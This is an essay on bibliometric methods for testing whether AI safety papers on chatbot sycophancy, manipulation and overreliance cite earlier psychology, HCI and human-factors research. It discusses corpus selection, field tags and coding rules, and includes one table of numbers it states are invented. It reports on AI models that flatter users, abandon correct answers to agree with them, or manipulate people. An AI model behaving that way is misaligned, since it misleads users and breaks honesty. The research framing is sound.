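# Do AI Safety Papers on Sycophancy, Manipulation and Reliance Cite Earlier Research? How to Count and What the Counts Show

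## What is being tested, and why anyone suspects a gap

Sycophancy, in research on AI, means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. The problem became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, were already writing about it. They also write about chatbots that manipulate people and about people who trust chatbots too much. Researchers in other fields had studied versions of all three long before. Social psychologists have studied flattery since the 1960s. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long examined operators who follow faulty automation. In the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) ran experiments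 on computers that praise their users. One can partly check whether the newer papers acknowledge this earlier work by counting how often it appears in their reference lists.

Nobody appears to have published such a count for papers on sycophancy, manipulation and reliance. Counts exist for nearby fields, and the closest is *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), which covers 1,156 articles that measure people's trust in AI and the 36,306 works they cite. The most cited work, a 2004 paper on trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See, appears in 25.9% of the reference lists, and a 1997 paper on the misuse of automation by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley appears in 10.0%. The count excludes studies that measured reliance but not trust, so it misses much of the research on overreliance.

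Other counts are less directly relevant. *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (Chen, 2023) found that papers from three leading HCI conferences between 2010 and 2020 increasingly cited other HCI papers. That fits the suspicion that outsiders overlook HCI, but these papers predate most work on sycophancy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) put homophily (the tendency of links to join like with like) at 83.1% in the AI safety and AI ethics literatures, which are a different pair of fields. Two teams have reviewed sycophancy papers, one covering 70 and the other 26, but they sorted the papers by definition and method, not by what they cite.

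### The behaviours and their older relatives

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the larger of those two reviews, found that 44 of the 70 papers cover models dropping a correct answer in favour of the user's mistake. Thirty cover open agreement with opinions, where no correct answer exists, and only 12 cover open praise of the user's character or abilities (one paper can fall under several heads). The smaller review, *A Scoping Review of Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Littlejohn and Garrard, 2026), also found little consistency between papers. Model rankings can depend on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how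 far models validate people who ask for personal advice. Anyone checking whether a sycophancy paper cites the relevant earlier literature therefore has to settle which behaviour the paper is about.

Manipulation is influencing people's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement. A sales chatbot manipulates a buyer when it invents a deadline rather than persuading with good reasons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use, along with fraud and cyberattacks. Sycophancy can arise without a malicious user, through ordinary training in which human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

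Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would be better. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Benk and colleagues point out that people can rely on a system they barely trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is usually unintentional and produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. Human-factors researchers have an older term, automation bias, for following automated advice without adequate checking.

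The oldest research related to sycophancy is the social psychology of ingratiation, which studies how people win favour through flattery, agreement or self-presentation. Its founding book is Edward E. Jones's *Ingratiation, a social psychological analysis* (1964). In *Alignment Without Understanding*, the communication scholars Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish flattery, which is overt and exaggerated praise, from ingratiation, which can be as quiet as conspicuously agreeing with a superior. Ingratiation research is therefore somewhat relevant to papers on models that merely agree, as well as to the dozen papers on praise.

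Experiments on computers that flatter are a much closer match. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task and gave them one of three types of feedback, to test whether a computer's flattery affects people as a person's would. The title used the word that safety researchers now use, a quarter of a century before the first papers in Ye and colleagues' review. The experiment belongs to the wider programme set out in *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996), a book on how people treat computers and television like real people and places. In one of its examples, preschool children who see a bag of popcorn on a television screen predict that the popcorn will spill if somebody turns the set upside down.

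Research on trust in automation developed around workplaces where misplaced trust is dangerous, such as cockpits. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper is a reasonable choice for the field's founding work. It distinguishes misuse, relying on automation too much, from disuse, relying on it too little, and treats both as failures. Lee and See later added the idea of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Anyone who writes that users should trust a chatbot "appropriately" is using their idea, whether or not they cite Lee and See.

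Media research contributes work on persuasion and on one-sided attachment to media figures. The founding text on attachment is Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's 1956 article "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction", about viewers who come to feel that they know a television host who has never met them. This resembles people's attachment to companion chatbots, except that a chatbot replies. On persuasion, the standard reference is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model of 1986, which holds that people sometimes weigh the merits of an argument and sometimes go by surface cues, such as how likeable the speaker is. Fogg's *Persuasive Computers* (1998) brought persuasion into HCI. It defines a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours, and proposes that a computer's intentions come from the people who design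 it, give it to others, or choose to use it.

### What a reference list can show

A paper's reference list names the works cited in its text. Each entry gives an author, a year, a title and usually a place of publication, so databases can store it and programs can count it. Bibliometrics uses these records to study research, including who cites whom, which works often appear together, and which keywords become more or less common. Benk and colleagues downloaded their reference data from Scopus, a commercial database of publications. They noted that bibliometrics gives no insight into what articles contain, so they also read the most-cited articles in each discipline.

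That caution matters even more for a question about acknowledgement, because the word can mean several things. A paper may cite an earlier study, describe it correctly, or build on it by using its findings to change a hypothesis, a design or the interpretation of a result. Papers do not always do all three. Benk and colleagues mention an earlier review of 83 articles on AI-assisted decisions. Those articles would have scored well on a count of references, but the review found that researchers took definitions of trust from the social sciences and then failed to integrate them into their experiments.

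*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems, tested on 877 people. To define sycophancy, the team, which includes several psychologists, drew on the AI literature and then, citing a "relative dearth of conceptual exploration", on five online dictionaries. The paper cites a lot of psychology, including a 1974 measure of interpersonal attraction, a 2000 scale of trust in automated systems, and handbooks on factor analysis. It cites no work on ingratiation and only one study of flattery, a 2010 marketing paper on why insincere flattery works, which it uses near the end to suggest that a person being flattered may judge the chatbot more kindly than an onlooker does. A count by discipline would therefore show many citations to earlier psychology, even though only one cited study is about the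 behaviour itself.

This is one conspicuous paper, and others do cite earlier research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, cites the 1986 elaboration likelihood model, a 2013 article from a leading social psychology journal and an encyclopedia entry on the ethics of manipulation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* has a section on the history of its subject that goes back to Parasuraman and Riley. Any gap may well be wider for sycophancy than for manipulation or reliance. A handful of papers cannot settle that, but the possibility is a reason to count the three topics separately.

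### The charge and the reply

Du and colleagues make the most direct accusation, writing that a "siloed treatment has produced a patchwork understanding" of AI sycophancy. They say that computer scientists try to detect or reduce the behaviour and often confuse it with hallucination (a model's factual errors), HCI researchers treat it as a design flaw, and communication researchers treat it as a persuasive tactic without defining it well. They are criticising all three fields, including their own, so safety researchers are only part of the target. They propose linking the subject to communication theory and to established work on human sycophancy. They support their criticism by describing the literature, and give no figure for how many papers ignore the older work.

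The idea of rediscovery used here comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when research communities share conferences and committees but talk past one another, this can encourage reinvention, with concepts from one subfield "rediscovered" in another "without cross-citation or learning". They are writing about AI safety and AI ethics, and do not refer to psychology or HCI. They measure how far papers on each side engage with the other, and raise reinvention only as a possibility.

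There is some evidence about why safety researchers might pass over older work on people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background tended to value research on human subjects less, and they collaborated less across disciplines. This finding is about research methods, and researchers who never run experiments on people can still read them. But the paper also gives an example of how neglecting research on people can lead to mistakes. Researchers in explainable AI, who build tools that show why a model gave its answer, assumed for years that explanations would help people work with AI. Experiments then showed that explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers.

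The reply is that the two groups study different things. An ingratiating employee wants something, such as a promotion, while a language model is a trained system whose outputs lean towards agreement. Germani and Spitale (2026) put this most strongly in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, arguing that sycophants have always acted for a purpose, from the malicious accusers of ancient Athens to modern flatterers, and that language models have no purposes. They would call the models complacent and keep "sycophantic" for the people who build them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, agree that the historical idea assumes human agency and motive. Even Du and colleagues, who want the older literature used, call the AI version "fundamentally different" because it goes only from machine to user, mostly occurs after the user states a view, and usually has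 no audience.

None of these papers concludes that safety researchers may skip the older work, but for some studies skipping it seems reasonable. A team might measure how often a model abandons a correct sum when the user objects, then change the training data and measure again. A 1964 book on how to win a boss's favour would probably add nothing to that study, so leaving it out of the reference list would be no fault.

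Some safety writing has kept the comparison with human schemers, which weakens the reply that research on human flatterers is about something else. Ye and colleagues trace early accounts that treated sycophancy as strategic or deceptive behaviour, before later researchers set motive aside. A 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, explained the danger by describing human sycophants, who do whatever keeps an employer happy in the short term.

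The argument that the older work doesn't apply is also weak where it concerns users. Germani and Spitale themselves trace the GPT-4o episode to human raters who rewarded cheerful and supportive answers. If that is the cause, the model behaved this way because people like agreement, which is what ingratiation researchers and Fogg and Nass set out to study. The older work can also apply to a machine that has no motives. Fogg proposed in 1998 that a computer's intentions come from the people around it, and Germani and Spitale make a similar move when they locate sycophancy in developers. Motive matters a good deal for what to call the behaviour, but much less for a paper that reports how flattering answers affect the people who read them, so a machine's lack of motive doesn't excuse a missing citation in such a paper.

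The proposed new name, "complacency," is also an existing term in research on overreliance, where it describes a person who stops checking the machine.

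## Choosing the safety papers to count

The first step in counting references is choosing which papers to include. Bibliometric researchers call this set of papers a corpus, and there is no official one for AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), faced this problem when it built an online almanac of AI research. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, there was no authoritative definition of safety research, so CSET staff wrote one, labelled articles with it over several rounds, and trained a classifier on the labels.

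A rough corpus does little harm when the aim is to show that a field is growing, but it matters more here because the rule for choosing papers can favour or exclude those that cite psychology.

### Searching for a word

The simplest method is to search for a word. Ye and colleagues searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and two open repositories for "sycophancy" together with terms such as "AI" and "LLM" (large language model), then added papers they already knew or that other researchers recommended. They kept a paper only if it used the word "sycophancy" for a model's behaviour and gave a definition, a test or clear examples. That left 70 papers, published from 2023 to 2026. The rule is sensible for their aim, which was to collect a wide range of definitions, and they state that the review is not exhaustive. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the same topic in the same year using different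 databases and ended up with 26 papers.

Ye and colleagues' rule causes trouble when the question is about older literature. It would exclude a paper that repeated Fogg and Nass's 1997 experiment with a modern chatbot and called the behaviour flattery, as Fogg and Nass did. Du and colleagues trace the term "sycophancy" to older research in organisational behaviour, social psychology and communication on strategic flattery, deference and ingratiation between people, although they think sycophancy works differently in AI. Researchers who use those older words for chatbots probably learned them from that literature and probably cite it. Requiring the word "sycophancy" therefore excludes the papers most likely to cite the older work, which makes the citation rate too low by an amount nobody has measured.

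Batzner and colleagues advise researchers who test models without measuring how people perceive the answers to write "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead of "sycophancy". A search for "sycophancy" would also miss papers that follow this advice. Since these papers involve no human participants, they are probably less likely than average to cite psychology, so missing them would push the rate up.

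Adding the older words to the search would help, but it would also bring in irrelevant papers, since "persuasion" and "trust" appear in many papers that have nothing to do with chatbots. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* avoids keywords altogether because AI concepts now appear in so many disciplines that a keyword search returns a lot of peripheral work. In *AI safety*, an early bibliometric study of the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. For some topics, such as verifiability, they never found terms that worked. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed, which is the more serious error here.

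### Taking whole conferences

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) instead used every main-track paper from five leading conferences, about 80,800 in all. Roytburg and Miller also started from conferences in their comparison of AI safety with AI ethics, discussed earlier, and they describe their filtering in enough detail to show where such a corpus can go wrong.

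They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 venues (four in machine learning, five in language processing, and three devoted to ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI). They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand from surveys of the two fields, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled themselves. The keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%. One reason may be that the safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation".

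So they added a second filter, in which a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each remaining title and abstract and judged whether the main topic was safety or ethics. This cut the set to 6,442 papers. They then classed each paper by the keywords it matched, which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. On a sample of 120 decisions, the model agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with the other 94%. They report a Cohen's kappa of .925 between the two humans. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 111 matching decisions out of 120 is exactly .925, so the figure looks like the uncorrected agreement rate.

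This corpus would be a poor choice for a study of sycophancy. The printed keyword list, which has about 80 of the 114 safety terms, contains "strategic manipulation" but not "sycophancy", "flattery", "persuasion" or "overreliance". A sycophancy paper can still be included if it mentions a term like "human feedback", "truthfulness" or "honesty". This favours papers on how training makes models agreeable over papers on how agreeable models affect people, and the second group has more reason to cite psychology.

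The choice of venues matters even more. Of the first 43 papers in Ye and colleagues' alphabetical table, 24 are listed in the references only as preprints, which are posted online before or without peer review. Ten appeared at one of Roytburg and Miller's 12 venues. The other nine include one paper each from *Science*, a digital medicine journal, a policy journal and CHI, the largest HCI conference. A corpus limited to the 12 venues would miss about three-quarters of the 43 papers, including the HCI work.

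Studies of conference papers also disagree about what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller also covered, and counted 2,182 as safety. It deliberately used a narrow definition, built around misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva and Oduro say their count differs from Roytburg and Miller's because the latter included robustness and explainability, and they call the scope of safety a definitional choice. Only 1.1% of their safety papers involve studies of people, compared with 10.5% of their ethics papers. An experiment on how flattery affects chatbot users would therefore be unusual among their safety papers, and their classifier might exclude it.

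### Following citations

Another method, called snowballing, starts from a few landmark papers and follows citations back to the works they cite or forward to the works that cite them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which predates the review already discussed, used snowballing to supplement a database search. The databases returned 2,666 papers, and snowballing from 11 influential papers added 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 papers in total after screening.

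For sycophancy, a natural starting point would be the 2024 conference paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which gave one of the first working definitions. Collecting every paper that cites it would catch those that use other words for the behaviour, but would miss work by, say, a marketing scholar who studies flattering chatbots and doesn't know the paper. Every paper collected this way cites safety research, so the collection suits only a study of researchers who already engage with that research.

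Citation clusters do something similar on a much larger scale. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications by how they cite one another. They worked in four steps:

1. They chose keywords for three areas: robustness, interpretability, and reward learning (getting a model to learn its objective from people).
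2. They listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of those, and dropped any cluster where less than 40% looked relevant.

Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. The method picks up papers that use unfamiliar terms because it groups papers by their citations, not their vocabulary. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that it still depends on the starting keywords and that the clusters change over time. The map had a major update before they published, and the clusters they described no longer existed in their original form. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the current version has nearly 92,000 clusters and uses text similarity as well as citations.

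Clusters have a worse problem when the aim is to measure citation. A sycophancy paper that cites a lot of social psychology may land in a cluster of social psychology papers. It would then drop out of the safety corpus because it cites the older literature, and the count would show a gap that the method had helped create. Using text similarity as well should reduce this effect but not remove it. Toner and Acharya also deliberately left out research on how people respond to different types of robots, which is closely related to work on trust in automation.

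A word search looks like the best of the four methods for this question, provided it includes the older words and someone reads the abstracts afterwards. It is slow, and people can always dispute the choice of words, but it doesn't use a paper's references to decide whether to include the paper.

### Why co-authorship cannot answer the question

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations. They linked authors who had written a paper together, and 83.1% of those links joined two people from the same community. The figures for each community are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link between the two communities counts once in the overall figure but is included in the figures for both. When they linked papers that share authors instead, the overall figure was 71.2%.

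The network includes only the 4,564 authors (22% of the total) with at least two papers in the set. Of these, 2,328 (51%) are "mixed" authors, whose papers match keywords from both fields. The definition of the measure mentions only safety-safety and ethics-ethics links, so it is unclear how mixed authors are counted. The two fields may be less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller prefer co-authorship to citations for several reasons. They regard it as standard practice in network studies of research, and they say people who write a paper together engage fully with each other's agendas. They consider citations noisy, one-directional, and an imperfect sign that anyone absorbed the cited work. They also note that AI papers have many authors (3.2 for every paper in this set), so the co-authorship networks are dense enough to analyse.

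These are good reasons in a study of whether two active research communities work together, but they don't apply to whether researchers know an older literature. Edward Jones published *Ingratiation* in 1964, so co-authorship can't show whether today's safety researchers know his work. A dense network is convenient for the mathematics but has no bearing on whether anyone read the book. The one-way direction of citations is a problem when studying how communities mix, but it suits a study of acknowledgement, because the newer paper should cite the older one.

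The complaint that citations are noisy applies here too, and is one more reason to read them as well as count them. But co-authorship is also noisy. A co-authorship study would record Rehani and colleagues' questionnaire as close contact between the fields because psychologists helped to write it, even though it cites nothing on ingratiation. Roytburg and Miller list among their limitations that their network measures social and institutional separation and does not capture the influence that citations would show.

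### Preprints and blog posts

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints for three reasons. Preprints have not been peer reviewed and may not represent the community. Many later appear at a conference, so the same paper could be counted twice. Finally, the researchers could not feasibly search for every relevant preprint without following links between authors, and following those links would distort a study of them.

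The last reason applies only to network studies. Ye and colleagues found preprints with an ordinary keyword search. Double counting is a real risk, but matching titles and keeping the latest version makes it manageable. This will miss some pairs because titles change. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that classifies conference papers, reports that 45 papers at one conference had changed their titles substantially between submission and final version. Keeping the latest version is also fairer to authors, since reviewers often ask them to add missing references.

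Peer review is a weaker reason to exclude preprints in safety than in most fields, because so much safety work never goes through it. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes researchers who share ideas across different media for speed, which makes the field hard for newcomers to follow. In 2020, Juric and colleagues complained that much interesting safety work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, which "makes idea sharing harder and reinventing more likely". They worried that safety researchers would repeat one another's work, but ideas from psychology could be overlooked in the same way. Excluding preprints would also remove most of the sycophancy papers under study, since 24 of those 43 are available only as preprints.

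Deciding whether to count blog posts is harder. Ye and colleagues cite Cotra's 2021 essay as early safety thinking on sycophancy, but it is not among their 70 papers. They found these mainly through academic databases, and the earliest is from 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that leaving out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers post and argue, is a limitation of their review. An essay like Cotra's can shape how a field thinks about a problem without mentioning Jones or Fogg.

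However, counting posts together with papers would be unfair, because essayists link to a few things and aren't expected to survey the literature. A sensible compromise is to leave posts out of the citation rate and record separately how often safety papers cite a post for an idea already in an older study.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

The most difficult choice is whom to count as an AI safety researcher. Any charge that these researchers ignore psychology depends on that choice, and the available rules give very different groups. The Effective Altruism Forum post covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences since 2019 and identifies 2,328 on AI safety. Of the roughly 2,300 whose full text could be checked, only about 600 had a confirmed tie to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the post's list. Five of the nine safety papers had such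 a tie in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most conference papers on safety now come from people outside the organisations usually associated with the term "AI safety community".

Research on sycophancy comes from an even wider mix of fields. Myra Cheng and colleagues published their experiments on flattering advice in *Science*, and Shomik Jain and colleagues presented theirs at CHI. For their survey of experts on sycophancy, Ye and colleagues invited researchers who study anthropomorphism and the psychological risks of AI as well as people who train models.

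A paper can count as safety research by its funding when its topic and method could as easily place it in psychology or HCI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), for example, studied how flattering chatbots affect people's view of human company. Its acknowledgements list money from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and from Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the Forum post's count of safety papers.

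Including such papers will probably raise the citation rate, because psychologists and HCI researchers learned the older literature as students and their reviewers expect to see it cited. The effect is not certain for any one paper, as the questionnaire by Rehani and colleagues shows, but it should be visible across dozens.

Whether to include papers by psychologists depends on the claim. If the claim is that research on AI sycophancy neglects earlier work, every paper on the topic belongs in the corpus, whoever wrote it. If the claim is about a community with its own training and habits, perhaps the corpus should leave out papers by psychologists. But a critic who excludes everyone with a background in psychology and then finds little psychology in the reference lists has partly caused that result by excluding them. Leaving them out also ignores that recruiting psychologists is one of the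 most effective ways for a field to acquire the older literature.

The rule should therefore rest on what a coder can check without opening the reference list, such as venue, affiliation, funding or the abstract's description of the work. The coder should fix the rule before counting and ideally repeat the count under at least one other rule.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the results can depend on which papers are counted. It has 100 papers on flattering or over-agreeable chatbots. "Safety tie" means that at least one author works for a safety organisation or has a grant from a safety funder.

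| Who wrote the papers | Papers | Papers citing earlier research on flattery or ingratiation |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists with a safety tie | 30 | 3 |
| Computer scientists without one | 40 | 6 |
| Psychologists and HCI researchers with a safety tie | 10 | 7 |
| Psychologists and HCI researchers without one | 20 | 16 |

The share of safety papers that cite the earlier research depends on which papers count as safety papers. Among papers by computer scientists with a tie to AI safety, 3 of 30 (10%) cite it. Among papers by anyone with such a tie, 10 of 40 (25%) do. If every paper on the topic counts, the figure is 32 of 100 (32%). A critic could therefore report 10% and a defender 32% without either of them having miscounted.

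## Deciding which references belong to the earlier literature

After choosing the papers, the person counting has to decide which of their references are earlier research on the same behaviour. If a sycophancy paper has 60 references, made up of one experiment on computers that flatter their users, one psychology article cited for a statistic, and 58 works about language models, only the experiment should count.

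One way to sort a paper's references is to have a program count the field tags, such as "psychology" or "computer science", that bibliographic databases attach to them. Another is for a person to write a rule for which subjects count, then apply it by reading titles and abstracts. Tags are much faster, and may be the only practical option for millions of references. But they are a poor tool for this question because they give a work's discipline rather than its subject.

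### What field tags catch and miss

Many citation studies take their field tags from Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's free database. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how the institute's staff labelled a number of journals and conferences by hand, gave each paper in them the same label as its venue, and trained a classifier on those papers. The classifier now sorts the database into 23 broad fields using only titles and abstracts, so a "psychology" tag means roughly that a paper's title and abstract resemble those in psychology journals.

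Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, used these tags to study how far research on large language models draws on psychology. They started with 25,843 papers from seven leading venues in machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. They kept the 3,962 with "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract, and downloaded their references from Semantic Scholar. They counted a reference as psychology if the database tagged it as psychology but not as computer science. About 25% of the papers (1,006) cited at least one psychology work, and those papers together cited 2,544 psychology works.

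A quarter is less impressive than it sounds, because at least four of the ten most-cited works are about statistics or rating scales. The top two, Joseph Fleiss's 1971 paper and Jacob Cohen's 1960 paper, present statistics for measuring how far raters agree. The ten also include Charles Spearman's paper on correlation and Rensis Likert's 1932 paper on the scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An engineer can ask three people to grade a chatbot's answers and report Fleiss's statistic without knowing anything about how people think. A paper that cites Fleiss for this purpose counts among the 1,006 even if it cites no other psychology.

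Of the other six works, three are about theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. The rest cover errors of judgement, a classification of educational goals, and why neural networks forget what they have learned. None is about flattery, persuasion or trust. Jiang and colleagues reasonably included measurement tools because they were tracing every kind of influence from psychology, and they point out that studies with human raters often cite agreement statistics. Someone asking whether AI researchers know the research on flattery has to exclude those citations.

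The same rule also leaves out too much. Excluding anything tagged as computer science presumably keeps out AI papers that use psychological vocabulary, but it also removes work that belongs to both fields, as a lot of HCI research does. For example, the rule would count Fogg and Nass's experiment on flattering computers only if the classifier tagged it as psychology and not as computer science, and the experiment could easily carry both tags.

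Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, made the opposite choice and counted a work with several tags once for each field. They studied 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 language-processing papers and found that 2.6% went to psychology. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, who don't count a work as psychology if it is tagged as both psychology and computer science. The more generous method doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes any AI paper that the classifier also tags as psychology, such as a test of whether a chatbot has a theory of mind.

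Semantic Scholar's tags have a published accuracy of 86%, but the test was lenient. According to MacMillan and Feldman's *New open source field of study classifier S2FOS*, human annotators gave each of 500 papers every field they thought reasonable, and the classifier was counted as right if any of its tags matched any of theirs. If the annotators had chosen psychology and computer science for Fogg and Nass's experiment, a computer science tag alone would have been counted as correct. Jiang and colleagues' rule works only if the whole set of tags is right, and nobody has reported how often it is. The classifier also gives at most one tag to a paper without an abstract, and Kinney and colleagues list 60 million of about 205 million papers as untagged.

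Even small errors add up when the test is whether a paper cites at least one psychology work. If the classifier wrongly tagged 1 in 100 non-psychology references as psychology, a paper with 50 references and no psychology would have about a 40% chance of passing (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). The true error rate may be much lower, but the 86% figure isn't enough to calculate it.

Finer categories might help. OpenAlex, another free database, sorts papers into 4,516 topics. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) reports that OpenAlex's model ranks the right topic first 53% of the time on average, and 72% of the time when it has a paper's title, abstract and citations. Accuracy is probably higher for broad fields, but OpenAlex has not reported it. The topics replaced older labels called Concepts, in which *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024)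 found widespread errors.

### An early count by hand

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, read the references instead of counting tags. They suspected that researchers building AI systems that explain their decisions were neglecting what psychologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists already knew about explanation. To check, they took the 23 articles listed as related work on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers compiled the list from suggestions by people in the field, and Miller and colleagues contributed nothing to it, so they could not have chosen papers to suit their argument. They excluded a survey of psychological research and five articles they judged off topic, which left 17.

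A reference counted as relevant social science if it met three conditions:

1. One of its main topics was how people explain things or decide what caused them.
2. It supported its claims with data from experiments on human behaviour.
3. It appeared outside computer science, or it appeared in a computer science venue but added to the understanding of explanation in general.

A paper scored 0 if none of its references met all three conditions and 1 if at least one did. It scored 2 if it also described an algorithm for generating explanations that drew on data from the social sciences.

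Miller and colleagues give different results in their text and their table. In the text, they write that only four of the on-topic articles cited relevant social science and that only one of those built a model on it. In the table, 11 papers score 0, four score 1, one scores 2, and one is undecided because they could not find a copy of a reference. A paper must cite relevant social science to score 2, so the table has five papers that cited it. The individual scores in their appendix also give five. They most likely took the four from the "1" column and forgot to add the paper that scored 2.

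The correct share is therefore 5 of 17 (29%), not 4 of 17 (24%), and it would rise to 6 of 17 (35%) if the missing reference qualified. The only score of 2 is also doubtful. It went to a 2005 survey of explanation in case-based reasoning, a technique that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones. Unless the survey sets out an algorithm of its own, it should have scored 1, and none of the 17 papers would then have built on social science in the way the rule requires. Miller and colleagues' general point still holds after these corrections, since they call the exercise a light scan and present it only as an illustration. But with only 17 papers, one paper changes the share by six percentage points, and readers could not find the mistake without the appendix.

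Two of their conditions work well for sycophancy, manipulation and reliance. The condition on a reference's main topic excludes Fleiss, Cohen and Likert, and the condition on venues allows HCI research, which the tag rule tends to miss. Requiring experimental data is too strict here, because it would exclude Horton and Wohl's 1956 essay on viewers' attachment to television hosts and Fogg's 1998 paper defining persuasive computers. A safety paper that cites either of them is clearly citing earlier research.

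### A topic rule for sycophancy, manipulation and reliance

A reference belongs to the earlier literature if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. One of its main subjects is the behaviour that the safety paper studies, either as people do it or as they respond to it. For sycophancy, that means flattery, ingratiation, and agreeing with someone to please them or under social pressure. For manipulation, it means persuasion, deception and undue influence. For reliance, it means trusting or depending on machines and advisers.
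2. It comes from psychology, HCI, human factors, or media and communication research. Consumer psychology and organisational behaviour count as psychology. A paper from a computer science conference qualifies if it adds to knowledge about people.
3. It offers a finding, a theory or a review. Statistics, questionnaires and survey methods don't qualify.
4. It appeared before the safety paper and is not about large language models.

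Without the second half of the last condition, a 2026 paper could qualify by citing a 2025 experiment on flattering chatbots, which is part of the new literature.

The coder reads titles and abstracts, and opens a work only when these leave some doubt. Search terms can pick out likely references:

| Older literature | Terms to look for | Counts for papers on |
|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation and conformity (social psychology) | ingratiation, flattery, praise, compliment, impression management, self-presentation, conformity, sycophant, yes-man | Sycophancy |
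| Social responses to computers (HCI) | computers as social actors, media equation, anthropomorphism, polite or flattering computers | Sycophancy |
| Persuasion and influence (psychology, media research, HCI) | persuasion, attitude change, compliance, elaboration likelihood, inoculation, deception, persuasive technology, dark patterns | Manipulation |
| Trust in automation (human factors) | automation, reliance, misuse, disuse, complacency, automation bias, calibration, decision aid, advice-taking | Reliance |
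| One-sided attachment (media research) | parasocial, para-social, companionship, emotional attachment | Any of the three, if the paper discusses attachment to chatbots |

Some of these terms are names of theories, which are useful because authors often cite a theory without describing its subject. Jiang and colleagues hired psychologists to list theories that are well known in psychology but little used in research on language models, including the elaboration likelihood model. Their list of theories about persuasion and deception also includes inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weak form of an argument helps people resist a stronger one.

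Broad terms such as "trust" do little harm in a list of 60 references. The greater risk is missing a relevant title that contains none of the terms, so the coder should still skim every entry.

Some references are hard to place, and the coder should settle them before counting starts. These are the decisions for the cases that seem most likely to come up:

- The questionnaire on trust in automated systems that Rehani and colleagues cite doesn't count, even for a paper on reliance, because researchers can borrow a questionnaire without learning when people trust machines too much.
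- The marketing study of insincere flattery that they cite does count, because consumer research of this kind is psychology in all but name.
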